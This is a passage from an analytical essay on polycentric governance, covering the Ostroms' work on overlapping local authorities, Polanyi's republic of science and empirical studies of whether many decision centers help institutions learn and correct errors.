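# Polycentric governance: whether many overlapping centers of decision help institutions learn

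## What polycentric governance means and where the idea came from

In polycentric governance, many independent authorities govern the same people or places under shared rules, and none has final authority over everything. The word goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009, turned it into a theory of government. They and their students have used it to study cities, police forces, water supplies and other shared resources. One of the theory's attractions is its claim that polycentric governance helps institutions learn. When many authorities try different things, people should find out sooner what works, and they should be able to fix a mistake in one place without first persuading everyone else that it was a mistake.

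The theory began as one side of an argument about American cities and their suburbs.

### The quarrel over metropolitan government

In the 1950s, a large American metropolitan area usually had no single government covering all of it. Federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts (single-purpose bodies, such as those for water supply or mosquito control) each governed some part of it, and their territories overlapped. Reformers objected to this arrangement, and *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) summarized their view as "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted to merge these bodies into one government for the whole area, which the political scientist Robert Wood had already named "Gargantua".

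The campaign to reduce the number of local governments was still going in 1970, when Congressman Henry Reuss wanted to use federal grants to push the states into drastically cutting the country's 81,000. He argued that small towns and counties could not attract specialists or afford modern equipment. Elinor Ostrom's *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* (1975) reviewed proposals of this kind and found that their backers mostly asserted, without testing, that having many governments led to bad services. Wood had conceded in 1958 that metropolitan reform might have misread the data, and added that "it has always been righteous".

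The reformers were responding to a real problem. Pasadena suffered badly from smog, and no city in southern California covered enough ground to control it, so the job moved up to county districts and then increasingly to the state. Ostrom and colleagues used this example too, and they accepted that harbors, airports and mass transit may need an organization as large as the metropolis, but they doubted that everything else did. They said that requests in a very large government have to travel so far up and down the hierarchy that a street or sidewalk improvement could take two or three years, even where the residents were paying for it. They declined to say in advance which arrangement was better. They argued that the patchwork might be working as a system, and that somebody should study it before abolishing it.

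They called such a patchwork a polycentric political system. It has many centers of decision, meaning bodies that can make and change rules or choices in some domain without another body's permission. The centers are formally independent of one another, but they take each other into account by competing, making contracts and running joint projects, or turning to what the article called "central mechanisms" to settle conflicts. They form a system to the extent that these interactions produce consistent and predictable behavior.

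The cases came from Southern California. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling municipal services to new cities on a large scale. It priced police work by the unit, which was a patrol car on continuous duty with its supporting services. A city that disliked the offer could do the work itself, and for some services it could hire a neighboring city or a private firm. When cities that pumped from the same underground basin quarreled over the water, they went to the state courts.

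The article argued that recourse to a court differs from Gargantua, its name for a single metropolitan government. A judge decides one case at a time, on issues that the parties have mostly defined, and has little control over them afterwards, whereas a metropolitan government would have standing power over all of them. The original wording still seems to have caused some discomfort, since the reprint in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991) has "mediating mechanisms" instead.

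Formal independence is the easiest part of the definition to check, but centers that are formally independent may not be independent in practice. Ostrom and colleagues wrote that whether the centers really function independently "is an empirical question in particular cases", and their history of the Los Angeles area gives an example. Los Angeles built the first big aqueduct into the area, then required neighboring communities to accept annexation if they wanted its water. They were formally free to refuse, but a town short of water had to choose between getting it and remaining a separate town.

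### Deciding on a service and delivering it

When Reuss complained about small towns, he assumed that whoever is responsible for a service must also perform it. The 1961 article separated provision from production. Provision means deciding what service a community will have, to what standard, and how to pay for it. Production means doing the work. A small city can run its own police patrols and buy laboratory analysis from the county sheriff, an arrangement Ostrom lists among the options for local governments. Patrols probably benefit little from a larger force and a good deal from officers knowing the streets. A crime laboratory has costly equipment that would sit idle most of the week in a small town. Residents keep control of both services because they decide what to buy.

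This refutes the simplest argument for merger, that small governments are inefficient because they are small. But the article also acknowledged drawbacks. A city that hires an outside producer has less direct control over the people doing the work and may hear less about what is happening on its streets. It also has to judge whether it is getting its money's worth, which is hard because public safety has no good unit of measurement.

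### Polanyi's word and Ostrom's rules

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) traced the term to the essays that Michael Polanyi collected in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi had spent the previous decade arguing against state direction of science. Struan Jacobs's *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* follows the underlying idea through its earlier names, "dynamic order" in 1941 and "spontaneous order" in 1948. Throughout, Polanyi contrasted it with an order in which an authority assigns each member a place. He thought the better kind of order depended on the number of units involved. Planning suits a small number, he argued, but a large number can only order themselves. His leading examples of self-ordering were markets, the common law and science.

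In a polycentric system, actors adjust to what the others have done, without a common superior to coordinate them. Polanyi illustrated this mutual adjustment with a frame of straight rods fastened together at joints. If the frame hangs from its top joint and a weight is added, every joint shifts. Calculating the final shape in one step requires accounting for each rod's pull on all the others at once, which quickly becomes unmanageable. One can approximate the shape by treating all the joints but one as fixed, finding where that joint comes to rest, and repeating this for each joint in turn until the joints barely move. Polanyi called this method "a perfect paradigm of coordination by independent mutual adjustments", in a passage that Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) reproduces.

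In a comment on that post, Paul Frijters asked how the result is efficient. He wrote that the frame reacts to the weight and that societies also react to pressure, "but not always for the better". The objection seems right, because successful mutual adjustment makes the parts fit one another but doesn't ensure that the resulting arrangement is good.

Ostrom adopted Polanyi's idea, including the general rules within which independent centers act, which the 1961 article had left out. Some readers had dismissed that article as a market model of government. Ostrom rejected the label but conceded that he, Tiebout and Warren had "seriously neglected" these rules. Traders can adjust to each other because somebody enforces property rights and contracts. Cities likewise need laws on how a town may incorporate, what it may tax, and who can sue it. The 1972 definition therefore describes a polycentric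 order as one in which many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Its opposite is a monocentric order, in which one office or body holds final authority to make, enforce and change the law.

Real countries lie between the monocentric and polycentric extremes, and Ostrom expected each kind of order to contain pockets of the other. A country can also move toward either extreme without changing its constitution. If a party boss gains control of the mayor, council, courts and county, the order becomes monocentric even though the offices remain legally separate.

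Polanyi assumed that a state needs a final authority at the top, which protects independence at lower levels. Ostrom, drawing on *The Federalist*, thought that government itself could be polycentric if its parts could enforce the rules against each other. This claim is much more ambitious, and if it holds, it does so only under conditions that Ostrom spelled out.

No agreed definition has emerged since. Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, found that different authors, and the same authors at different times, stress structure, process or results. His own definition includes all three, and the results include efficiencies of scale and the capacity for self-government. This is reasonable as a description of an ideal, but it would make the theory impossible to test, because an arrangement that failed to produce those results would no longer count as polycentric.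 A testable definition has to rest on structure and process, leaving the results to be investigated.

### Arrangements that resemble it

Polycentric governance differs from delegated decentralization. A national ministry or a company can give its regional offices or branches a great deal of freedom, but headquarters can still reverse any decision it dislikes. A center of decision in a polycentric order has powers that no superior can withdraw at will. American cities have real but only partial independence, since they hold their powers under state law, which a state legislature can rewrite.

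"A polycentric political system is not a market", as Ostrom put it. People's confusion of the two annoyed Ostrom, but it was understandable, because a market is a polycentric order by Polanyi's definition. If a town cleans its air or gets rid of its mosquitoes, everyone in town benefits whether or not they have paid. Each resident is tempted to let the others pay, so private sellers will supply too little. Someone has to organize the residents as a group and tax them before producers can compete.

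Federalism overlaps more with polycentricity. The political scientist William Riker defined it narrowly: a country is federal if two levels of government rule the same land and people, each has at least one area in which it is autonomous, and something guarantees that autonomy. This definition covers only those two levels. It leaves out the school board, the water district and the neighboring city, and does little to specify whether any of them respond to each other. Ostrom preferred a broader definition of federalism that comes close to polycentricity, and pointed out that the formal label can mean little, since the Soviet Union had a federal-sounding name but its party leadership ran everything.

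In a balance of power, two hostile states with armies on a common border make their own decisions and adjust carefully to each other, but neither can enforce a rule against the other except by force. Without general rules, mutual adjustment among the strong may amount to a truce whose terms can change whenever one of them gets stronger. Ostrom and colleagues suggested that their concept could apply to international affairs, but under the 1972 definition it would apply only where states have accepted rules that actually bind them.

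### What would count as learning

Institutional learning is a lasting change in rules or practice that people make because evidence shows it works better. Both Ostroms had something like this in mind. Vincent Ostrom wanted reforms to serve as political experiments, with rival camps predicting the results beforehand. Elinor Ostrom wanted the theory behind a reform stated plainly enough that practice could prove it wrong.

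Many arguments for polycentric government fall short of this standard. A hundred towns can run different fire departments for fifty years and never compare them. The Ostroms' police studies found that small departments did well at a given moment, which is useful to know but does not show that any department changed because of what another had found. Residents can leave a badly run town for a better one while both towns carry on as before. A council that copies its neighbor because a state grant requires it has changed its rules without learning anything. In a clear positive case, a town would try shared emergency dispatch and publish its response times. Its neighbors would then adopt the system because of those figures and keep it after the officials who introduced it had left. Even then, a single metropolitan government could have tried the same thing in one district first. The theory holds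 only if many centers do this more often, sooner or at lower cost than one center would.

Real cases are less clear. Los Angeles's neighbors eventually blocked any further water scheme that lacked consent, and a coalition of cities then formed a joint district to bring in water from the Colorado River. The change lasted and was very likely an improvement. But according to the 1961 account, resistance forced it, and nobody seems to have compared the results of different arrangements.

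The federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (ACIR), another awkward example, called the fragmentation of local government "tragic for urban America" in 1974. But its report *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987) favored local choice and variety, and cited research in support. The research may have changed the commission's position, but a change of personnel may explain as much. Vincent Ostrom's 1991 book acknowledges both the commission's chairman, Robert Hawkins, and the report's principal author, Ronald Oakerson, as people with whom he had discussed his work. The report was also only advice until a legislature acted on it.

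The 1961 article already described how many centers might learn, and gave a reason to doubt that they would. Ostrom and colleagues argued that where local governments lie close together and information about their performance is public, residents can compare them, which puts pressure on those that lag behind. But local administrators also dislike open conflict, because it invites a higher authority to step in. So they agree on common professional standards, negotiate in private, and tend to suppress information about their differences. Legally independent cities can thus eliminate much of the variety, and most of the comparison, that their residents would need in order to learn from them.

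## The Ostroms' argument that overlapping authorities correct errors

The Ostroms assumed that all officials make mistakes, and did not think those in small towns were wiser than those in large ones. They wanted to know which arrangement of authorities would find and repair mistakes soonest. Their answer, spread over several works, was that many centers of decision try different rules, and the people living under those rules notice the results. Other centers compare the results and copy what works. A bad choice does damage in only one place, and people whom one authority ignores can leave it or appeal to another.

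Each link in this chain rests on premises that may not hold.

### From a local mistake to a better rule

A dozen fishing villages along a coast might each set their own rules on nets and seasons. Trying different rules makes sense only if nobody can work out the best ones in advance. Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) described the search for better rules as "daunting" and treated policies as experiments. For people to learn much from these experiments, the villages must also choose different rules. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby (2018) pointed out in a chapter of *Governing Complexity* that polycentricity doesn't prevent all the centers from settling on the same policy. If every village uses the same net, people can learn little more from all twelve than they could from one.

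Next, the fishers have to work out what a rule does. They can see their catch, but a poor season may come from the nets, warm water or bad luck. Public services are often even harder to judge. Vincent Ostrom conceded in 1972 that because their output is so hard to measure, users struggle to evaluate providers, and managers have little incentive to look for better methods. He thought that having some small providers would help, since a user has less voice in a large agency that offers many services. Small providers give complaints a better chance of being heard, but they don't make results easier to measure.

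One place can copy another only if news of the results reaches it, the two places are similar enough for the experience to apply, and its officials want to improve. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Elinor Ostrom argued that the main advantage of a polycentric approach is that it encourages experiments at several levels. People would then develop ways to assess the costs and benefits of a strategy in one ecosystem and compare them with results elsewhere. But she wanted information networks and monitoring to link the units, and somebody has to set these up and pay for them. A village may also prefer to let its neighbors take the risk of trying something new, and if every village waits, nobody tries anything.

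A fisher whom the council ignores may move up the coast or appeal to another authority, such as a court. Moving helps only those who can afford it, and an appeal helps only if the other authority has real power and does not answer to the council. An appeal also provides more information, because it puts a specific complaint before someone who has to respond to it, while a council may never find out why a family left.

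Finally, the damage from a bad rule has to stay local. Elinor Ostrom argued in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* that a single authority for the whole coast must test each new rule everywhere at once, while separate authorities can contain a failure. This protects the coast only if the villages fail independently. If they all follow the same consultant's advice or fish the same migrating stock, dividing authority among them offers little protection.

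 Copying matters most, because a single center can also learn from its own mistakes.

### What goes wrong with a single center

Vincent Ostrom argued that a chain of command has serious limits unless an "Omniscient Observer" leads it and every subordinate obeys perfectly. Real leaders have limited knowledge and become overloaded, and their subordinates distort reports to please them. Leaders then lose control of their subordinates' actions, and the results differ more and more from what they expect. *Vincent Ostrom's Revolutionary Science of Association* (Fotos 2015) summarizes the later versions of this argument as the claim that a highly centralized design works only with all-competent officials, all-knowing legislators and a perfect, uniform system of laws.

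This holds central government to a very high standard. No government is omniscient, and many centralized ones work tolerably well. They can audit their offices, survey the public and try a policy in one district first. Village councils can be misled by flattery too. The argument therefore shows that a single center will make errors, but not that it will make more than many centers would. Many centers can, however, add evidence that subordinates do not control. An official can hide a failing fishery from the minister, but will find it harder to hide the success of an independently run fishery nearby.

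Ostrom also noticed that power can disperse by accident. When leaders lose control of a hierarchy, their subordinates begin to act for themselves, and the result may resemble a polycentric order. He attributed this dispersal to corruption, since nobody had designed it to uphold independence or self-government.

Vincent Ostrom applied the argument to large American cities, whose troubles he blamed on the size of their governments. When one unit governs a million people, he wrote, no individual's voice counts for much, and the poorest and least educated have the least voice. He wanted neighborhoods to have governments of their own. Reformers instead blamed the suburbs for letting well-off families escape responsibility for the poor, and proposed a regional government that could draw on everyone's resources. Such a merger could serve as one of the political experiments Ostrom called for if researchers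 compared the merged area with others, although the places that choose to merge may differ in ways that also affect the outcome.

### Who can enforce the rules against a ruler

Independent centers need general rules, and someone has to enforce them. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a country can have one system of law only if some person or assembly has final authority to make, enforce and change it. In his view, this sovereign stands above the law because it is the source of law. The legal theorist John Austin concluded in 1832 that constitutional law is only "positive morality", meaning that a constitution can express moral views about how rulers ought to behave, but nobody can enforce it against them.

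This account of the two is Vincent Ostrom's, and he agreed with them about states that have a single center. Expecting a ruler to enforce a constitution against himself is like expecting someone to enforce a contract he made with himself. But Ostrom took this as a reason to avoid a single center. He argued that reformers who merge a polycentric system into one hierarchy give up the possibility of an enforceable constitution.

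Vincent Ostrom drew his alternative from Alexander Hamilton and James Madison's essays in *The Federalist*. In this design, several bodies have powers of their own and each can veto or limit what the others do, with no specialized enforcer guarding the constitution. The government cannot amend the constitution on its own. State and federal jurisdictions overlap, so a person can seek a remedy from more than one of them. Individuals can also assert their rights against officials in court. Ostrom added that some citizens must be willing to disobey a law they believe unconstitutional, and to accept punishment if they lose their case.

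This matters for learning because officials often benefit from bad rules. If they can also change the constitution and control the courts, they can make a mistake permanent. Ostrom thought basic reforms against the interests of those in power could happen only where "political stalemates are possible".

A follower of Hobbes would reply that when these bodies disagree, somebody must make the final decision, and whoever makes it is the sovereign. One possible answer is that no single body makes the final decision on everything. A court may settle a case, but legislators control the court's budget, and voters can replace the legislators. This arrangement works well enough as long as everyone accepts the outcome.

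The argument is less convincing when an official who commands armed men refuses to comply. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. Because jurisdictions overlapped, the students could turn to a federal court, which ordered the governor to stop obstructing them. But they could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent soldiers. Ostrom was right that a second authority could correct the first, but the correction depended on a national executive with far more force than the state. General rules may not need a center that decides everything, but they do seem to need one strong enough to overcome a defiant member. The remaining safeguard is that power within this stronger government is also divided.

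*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical articles and found some cases in which multiple veto points slowed decisions. A veto can protect a town's unusual experiment from a hostile majority, but it can also protect a bad general rule from repeal.

### The boss who captures every office

Separate offices provide little protection if one organization chooses everyone who fills them. Vincent Ostrom drew on the political writer Moisey Ostrogorski to explain how an order with many separate offices becomes monocentric in this way. Appealing to a constituency of more than 100,000 people is expensive, which favors those who assemble slates of candidates and run their campaigns as a regular business. The political boss who does this must recover the costs, and officials who owe their positions to him can repay him by using public powers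 as he directs.

A boss of this kind can break several links in the chain at once. Officials don't want to publish embarrassing figures, and a resident who appeals from one office to another finds that the second is also run by the boss's allies. Ostrom held that avoiding this requires that no single set of decision makers dominate all the decision structures. He found some reassurance in American history. Bosses built strong machines in several cities and states in the late nineteenth century, but nobody had ever controlled every center of decision in the country, so reformers always had somewhere to start.

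This condition is too lenient. Ostrom acknowledged that the machines brought substantial corruption and weakened law enforcement, and they did so without dominating the whole country. For someone living in a city run by a machine, it mattered more whether the officials who could correct a mistake were independent of those who had made it.

Researchers disagree about whether having many centers makes capture harder. Baldwin and colleagues found at least four studies in which polycentric governance was vulnerable to manipulation by powerful actors, and at least two suggesting that it could help avoid capture. A lobbyist may find several levels of government harder to control than one. But Carlisle and Gruby warned that powerful participants can dominate the forums where the centers meet and skew the information that passes between them, so they may not need to control each center.

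### What Ostrom required in 1972

Vincent Ostrom did not claim that every polycentric system works well. He named three conditions for efficiency:

- The units of government must match the scale of the effects they deal with.
- They must develop cooperative arrangements for activities that benefit them jointly.
- They must have some other way of settling the conflicts that they cannot resolve between themselves.

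Matching a government to the scale of a problem also depends on who caused the harm and who gained from it. Ostrom argued that the federal government's efforts since 1946 to maintain full employment had caused inflation, which hurt people with little bargaining power. Cities could not repair this harm, and he thought it wrong to make local property-tax payers try. The federal government should compensate the losers, he argued, because it had caused the harm and collected much of the gain through income tax. The economics is open to dispute, but the example shows that he did not want to give every problem to the smallest available government. A mismatch of scale also interferes with learning. If one town's smoke drifts over another, the people who breathe it cannot vote to change the rule that allows it.

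Three further conditions concern whether a polycentric order can organize itself, without a planner to assemble it:

- People must be able to enter and leave, and have reasons to create the organizations that the order needs.
- They must have incentives to enforce the general rules.
- They must be able to revise those rules when circumstances change.

Entering a private market may mean starting a firm, but entering mosquito control means creating a public body with the power to tax, so the law has to give its founders a way to do that. On enforcement, Ostrom pointed to traders who deal with each other regularly and set up their own arbitration because it costs less than going to court. They gain directly from having disputes settled, so they don't need civic virtue to motivate them.

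The ability to revise the rules is the most demanding of the three, because Ostrom assumed that people could know which rules produce which consequences, and a polycentric order is supposed to help them learn this. The argument can survive this circularity, since people may know enough to design a tolerable first set of rules, learn from the results and improve them. But if they understand very little about the effects of their rules, having many centers does not ensure that they will correct them.

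### Whether overlap adds anything

Most of the chain would work without overlapping jurisdictions. If each village had sole authority over its own bay, villages could still try different rules, copy each other and keep failures local, and an unhappy fisher could still move. Jurisdictions overlap when a second authority has power over some of the same people or problems.

Overlap helps most clearly by letting people appeal to another authority without moving house. It can also provide a backup when local governance fails. In Maine's lobster fishery, an example that Carlisle and Gruby took from earlier research, local groups of lobster fishers control who may fish and make some of the everyday rules, while state law protects the breeding stock. State regulators have stepped in when local failures threatened the fishery. If each bay had been governed entirely separately, there would have been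 nobody to step in. Overlap may also help information spread, since officials who share responsibilities have more reason to deal with each other.

But a second authority can make the first one careless. Carlisle and Gruby also described Evan Lieberman's research on the control of infectious disease in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies were responsible for the same or similar tasks. Citizens did not know whom to blame, and each body could neglect its work in the hope that another would do it. In Maine, by contrast, the state and the fishers mostly did different jobs. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that overlap helps when one authority can step in after another visibly fails, and does harm when nobody can tell which one failed.

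Appeals can also gradually reduce the variety. Carlisle and Gruby noted that when people ask a higher level of government to resolve a conflict, decisions tend to become more centralized, and local officials lose some freedom to find their own solutions. They therefore favored a choice of formal and informal methods, including mediation and arbitration. Overlap best supports the Ostroms' argument when the higher authority can correct an abuse and then leave the lower one to govern.

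### A market model or a defense of the status quo

When critics called the 1961 article a market model, Vincent Ostrom replied that if it were only that, everyone should reject it, because markets fail to supply public goods. He also accepted that competition between public bodies can do harm, and that their cooperation can turn into collusion "to raid the public treasury". His remedy relied on injured people complaining to other officials, which again raises all the questions about whether those officials are independent.

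The charge has more force against exit. Charles Tiebout, who co-wrote the 1961 article, had proposed that residents show their preferences by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them. Ostrom expected people's racial biases to affect their choice of town too. He suspected that housing markets caused more segregation than town boundaries did, and noted that large cities were segregated inside a single boundary, but he left the question to research. Whichever causes more segregation, a thriving suburb may have found a better way to run its schools, or it may have attracted richer families. Neighbors who copy its policies without knowing which may not improve anything.

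Other critics said that the theory merely justified existing arrangements. Ostrom answered that any successful explanation of those arrangements will make them look orderly, but that a good theory should also predict what would happen if people changed them. His own proposals were not conservative, since he wanted to break up the governments of large cities.

He does invite the charge when he argues that truly chaotic arrangements would not last, so an arrangement that persists must have some underlying order. That may be true, but the order may consist of officials protecting their positions. Several of the studies Baldwin and colleagues reviewed described complexity blocking change or sending people back to the old arrangements. So the age of a patchwork of governments is not evidence that anyone in it has been learning.

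### Later accounts of when these systems adapt

Carlisle and Gruby gathered the scattered claims about shared natural resources into one model. They kept the 1961 definition almost unchanged and listed conditions that may help such a system deliver its supposed benefits. Five of these bear directly on its capacity to adapt:

- The centers use different rules.
- General rules and norms set limits but leave room for experiments and new participants.
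- The centers take part in forums or other links through which they can deliberate and learn.
- People can hold decision makers accountable.
- There are various formal and informal ways to resolve conflicts.

Carlisle and Gruby's account explains learning better than Ostrom's 1972 conditions because it explicitly requires the centers to do different things and to share what they find. Ostrom had asked whether a polycentric order could work efficiently and sustain itself, and his six conditions included neither requirement.

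They also acknowledged that the existing research from which they drew the model's conditions did not allow them to say which were necessary and which merely helpful. This makes the model hard to test, because when a polycentric system fails, a defender can nearly always find some condition that it did not fully meet. To make the model easier to test, researchers would have to state beforehand how much autonomy or accountability is enough, and then see whether systems that reach that level adapt better.

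Carlisle and Gruby applied the model to the Northern Reef of Palau, an island nation in the western Pacific. Local communities had once governed the fishery, but state and national governments and conservation groups later took on large roles. Carlisle interviewed 103 people for the wider project, and nearly everyone said that fish had declined substantially over several decades. The researchers concluded that the new system was polycentric but did not fully achieve the expected benefits, partly because, as it formed, higher levels of government had gained power at the expense of local autonomy and traditional leaders.

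In a review of 179 articles on polycentric governance, Baldwin and colleagues found nearly a dozen reporting that it gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, and at least five cautioning that experimentation does not happen automatically. But most of the articles covered two years or less, too short a time to tell whether a new rule worked and then lasted. One exception compared lobster fisheries in Maine and Nova Scotia over time. Fishers in Maine could change their rules in response to the results they saw. In Nova Scotia this feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined. With only two fisheries, other differences between them could account for the outcome, but the study followed rules and results long enough to observe the kind of correction the Ostroms had in mind.

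## Polanyi's republic of science and evidence from research communities

Few studies of polycentric government follow a rule long enough to show whether anyone learned from it. Scientists leave a better record because they publish results with names and dates, which lets other researchers see who took up an idea, who ignored it, and sometimes whether it was true. Science was also one of Polanyi's leading examples of an order without a director. In *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), he called it a "highly simplified model of a free society" because scientists choose their own problems and still build on each other's work.

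### Why the helpers need to see each other

Polanyi argued that scientists need to see each other's results, unlike people shelling peas, who get through the same number of peas whether they sit together or in separate rooms. Without each other's results, scientists would soon use up the problems that their existing knowledge suggested, and progress would stop.

Polanyi illustrated this with a large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces in any one share will fit together. Giving every helper a full set of pieces is only slightly better, since the team will hardly outperform its best member working alone. Putting one person in charge of every move wastes the helpers, because the team can then think no faster than that person. He proposed letting everyone work on the same puzzle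 in sight of the others. Whenever someone fits a piece, the rest look for the next step this makes possible. Each helper can watch one stretch of the edge and one lot of pieces, so the person best placed to make a move usually makes it.

The helpers with duplicate sets make many independent attempts but gain almost nothing from them until they can see each other's work, which shows why having many centers of decision is not enough.

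But a jigsaw is an unusually easy case, because everyone can see at once whether a piece fits, and all the helpers want the same picture. A village that changes its fishing rules may wait years for an ambiguous result. Polanyi also compared his solution with a very poor director, who insists on making every move. A better director could assign each group a corner of the puzzle and let them work on it independently. This would be delegated decentralization, and the example doesn't show that it would be slower than his solution.

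### How standards spread without anyone in charge

Scientists have to judge one another's contributions, but Polanyi noted that none of them understands more than a tiny fraction of science. He answered that each can judge work in their own specialty and in some neighboring fields. A physical chemist can tell good work from bad in parts of physics, and some of the physicists working there can do the same in parts of astronomy. These overlaps form chains that cover all of science. Scientists in neighboring fields who judge the same work come to agree on its merit, so similar standards spread from field to field. Polanyi described scientific authority as "established between scientists, not above them".

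These standards are the general rules of the republic. Scientists enforce them when they referee papers, fill university posts and review textbooks. Vincent Ostrom hoped that the parts of a government could enforce rules against each other without a sovereign, and science comes close to an existing example. Enforcement is easier in science than in government, though, because a journal can uphold its standards by declining a paper, without using force.

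The Ostroms valued overlapping jurisdictions because a second authority might give a different answer from the first, whereas overlap in Polanyi's network makes the answers more alike. A researcher can take a rejected paper to another journal, but the better the network works, the more likely that journal is to reject it for the same reason.

Polanyi knew that scientists could suppress good ideas when they judged each other's work. He listed three criteria by which they judge a contribution. It must be plausible in light of current knowledge. It should have scientific value, which depends on its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge and the interest of its subject. And it should be original, which he measured by how much it surprises other scientists. The first two criteria encourage conformity, while originality rewards dissent. Scientists therefore teach an orthodoxy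 and give their highest honors to people who overturn parts of it.

Polanyi gave an example of scientific orthodoxy working well. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

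### The theory that Polanyi's colleagues rejected

Polanyi had also seen orthodox scientists wrongly reject his own work. In 1914 he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which a gas collects on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. He thought the solid attracts gas molecules over some distance, so that they build up in a layer several molecules deep. Physicists of the time believed the forces were electrical, and that the nearest molecules would screen the others from the attraction. When he presented the theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber objected. Chemists instead adopted Irving Langmuir's rival theory, in which the layer is one molecule thick. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to describe an attraction between atoms that the molecules in between do not screen. This removed the main objection, but most chemists continued to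 neglect Polanyi's theory for many years.

Polanyi told this story in the journal *Science* in 1963, in an essay subtitled *Authority in Science Has Its Uses and Dangers*. He defended the authority that had rejected him, arguing that scientists cannot investigate every claim that contradicts what they know and that most such claims are wrong. He called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable, "even though its dangers are an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

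This defense works better for the years before 1930 than for those after. At first, his critics were relying on the best physics available. Once London had answered them, chemists had much less reason to ignore the theory, and habit seems a more likely explanation for their continued neglect than judgments of plausibility. The correction came from a neighboring field, as the idea of overlapping neighborhoods would suggest, but the same network had first spread the objection, and had done so faster than it spread the answer.

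A single center can do more harm. Nobody banned Polanyi's theory, and he built a successful career on other subjects, whereas the Soviet authorities, he noted, had stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. Neither his case nor Rayleigh's shows how often scientific opinion is wrong, because historians can find the rejected theories that someone later revived but not the good ones that everybody forgot.

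### Whether the number of funders matters

Polanyi argued that research grants should go to the scientists and subjects that scientific opinion judges most promising. As long as they do, he thought, it makes no difference whether the money is public or private, or whether it comes from a few sources or many.

The claim follows from its premise, since ten foundations that consult the same scientific opinion will give an applicant the same answer. But the other nine then add money without adding behavioral diversity (real differences in what separate centers do in the same situation). Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may suppress original work for a time. A funder with unusual tastes could rescue some of that work, but his premise leaves out this benefit because it assumes that funders have no tastes of their own.

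Polanyi's republic of science also assumes that scientists choose their own research problems. Polanyi thought that attempts to steer research toward useful ends would fail, because nobody can predict its uses. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio panel. Asked about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story illustrates his point about prediction, but the bomb also came from an enormous project that a government had directed toward a purpose. Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly take on such work.

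When funders do choose the problems, their number matters a great deal. A scientist whose question does not interest one funder can go to another, but if there is only one, every scientist has to follow its priorities. Polanyi noticed something like this in Britain after the war, when the state took over much of the cost of expanding the universities and they increasingly competed for the approval of a single body, the Treasury. He found it reassuring that the universities still chose their own professors.

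Polanyi's main evidence against central coordination was an episode that began in 1945. A committee that distributed government funding to universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi objected that universities did better by hiring the best person available in any subject. Manchester had filled its physics chair this way four times in a row, and each professor had brought a different specialty that was rare at the time. He still helped compile the chemistry list, which he thought was vague and trivial. The Royal Society eventually made seven recommendations, with little apparent effect. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, the university's professor of physical chemistry.

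Polanyi concluded that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way new fields emerge by themselves. The episode supports a weaker conclusion, because the Royal Society could only advise and the universities could ignore its advice. A funder that paid only for the subjects on its list would have had more influence, for better or worse.

### What the picture leaves out

Critics consider Polanyi's republic of science idealized, and some have linked it to his politics. He was associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek and belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, a group founded to defend market liberalism. His main opponents were British scientists who wanted the government to plan research for public benefit. This background doesn't make his argument wrong, but it may help explain why he compared the ideals of scientists with the failures of planners.

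Polanyi also left out of his argument the "vast amount" of science done in industrial and government laboratories. An employee whose manager chooses the project is not a center of decision as a professor is. When a company keeps its results secret, as leading AI developers often do, other scientists cannot build on them.

Polanyi nevertheless extended the model to society as a whole. In a footnote he suggested that experts with overlapping knowledge could compare the claims of thousands of government departments, much as scientists compare discoveries in different fields. His ideal society was devoted to the pursuit of excellence, and the popular will had no part in that pursuit. The Ostroms, by contrast, expected residents to notice when a service was bad and do something about it. Scientists can settle many disputes by professional standards, but residents may reasonably disagree about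 what a town should try to achieve.

The empirical studies that follow address the narrower question of whether scientists who are formally free to choose their problems act independently, and whether it helps when they do.

### What outsiders do after a star dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They defined each subfield with an algorithm that groups papers by content and ignores citations and collaborations. They matched these subfields with 31,142 others in which a comparable scientist was still alive,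 and compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups after the death.

Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, which offset the loss after five years. The increase came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. It was largest among the most-cited 1 percent of papers, at about 38 percent, with no clear change among the least cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on more recent research and on ideas from other fields. They did not usually overturn what the star had established.

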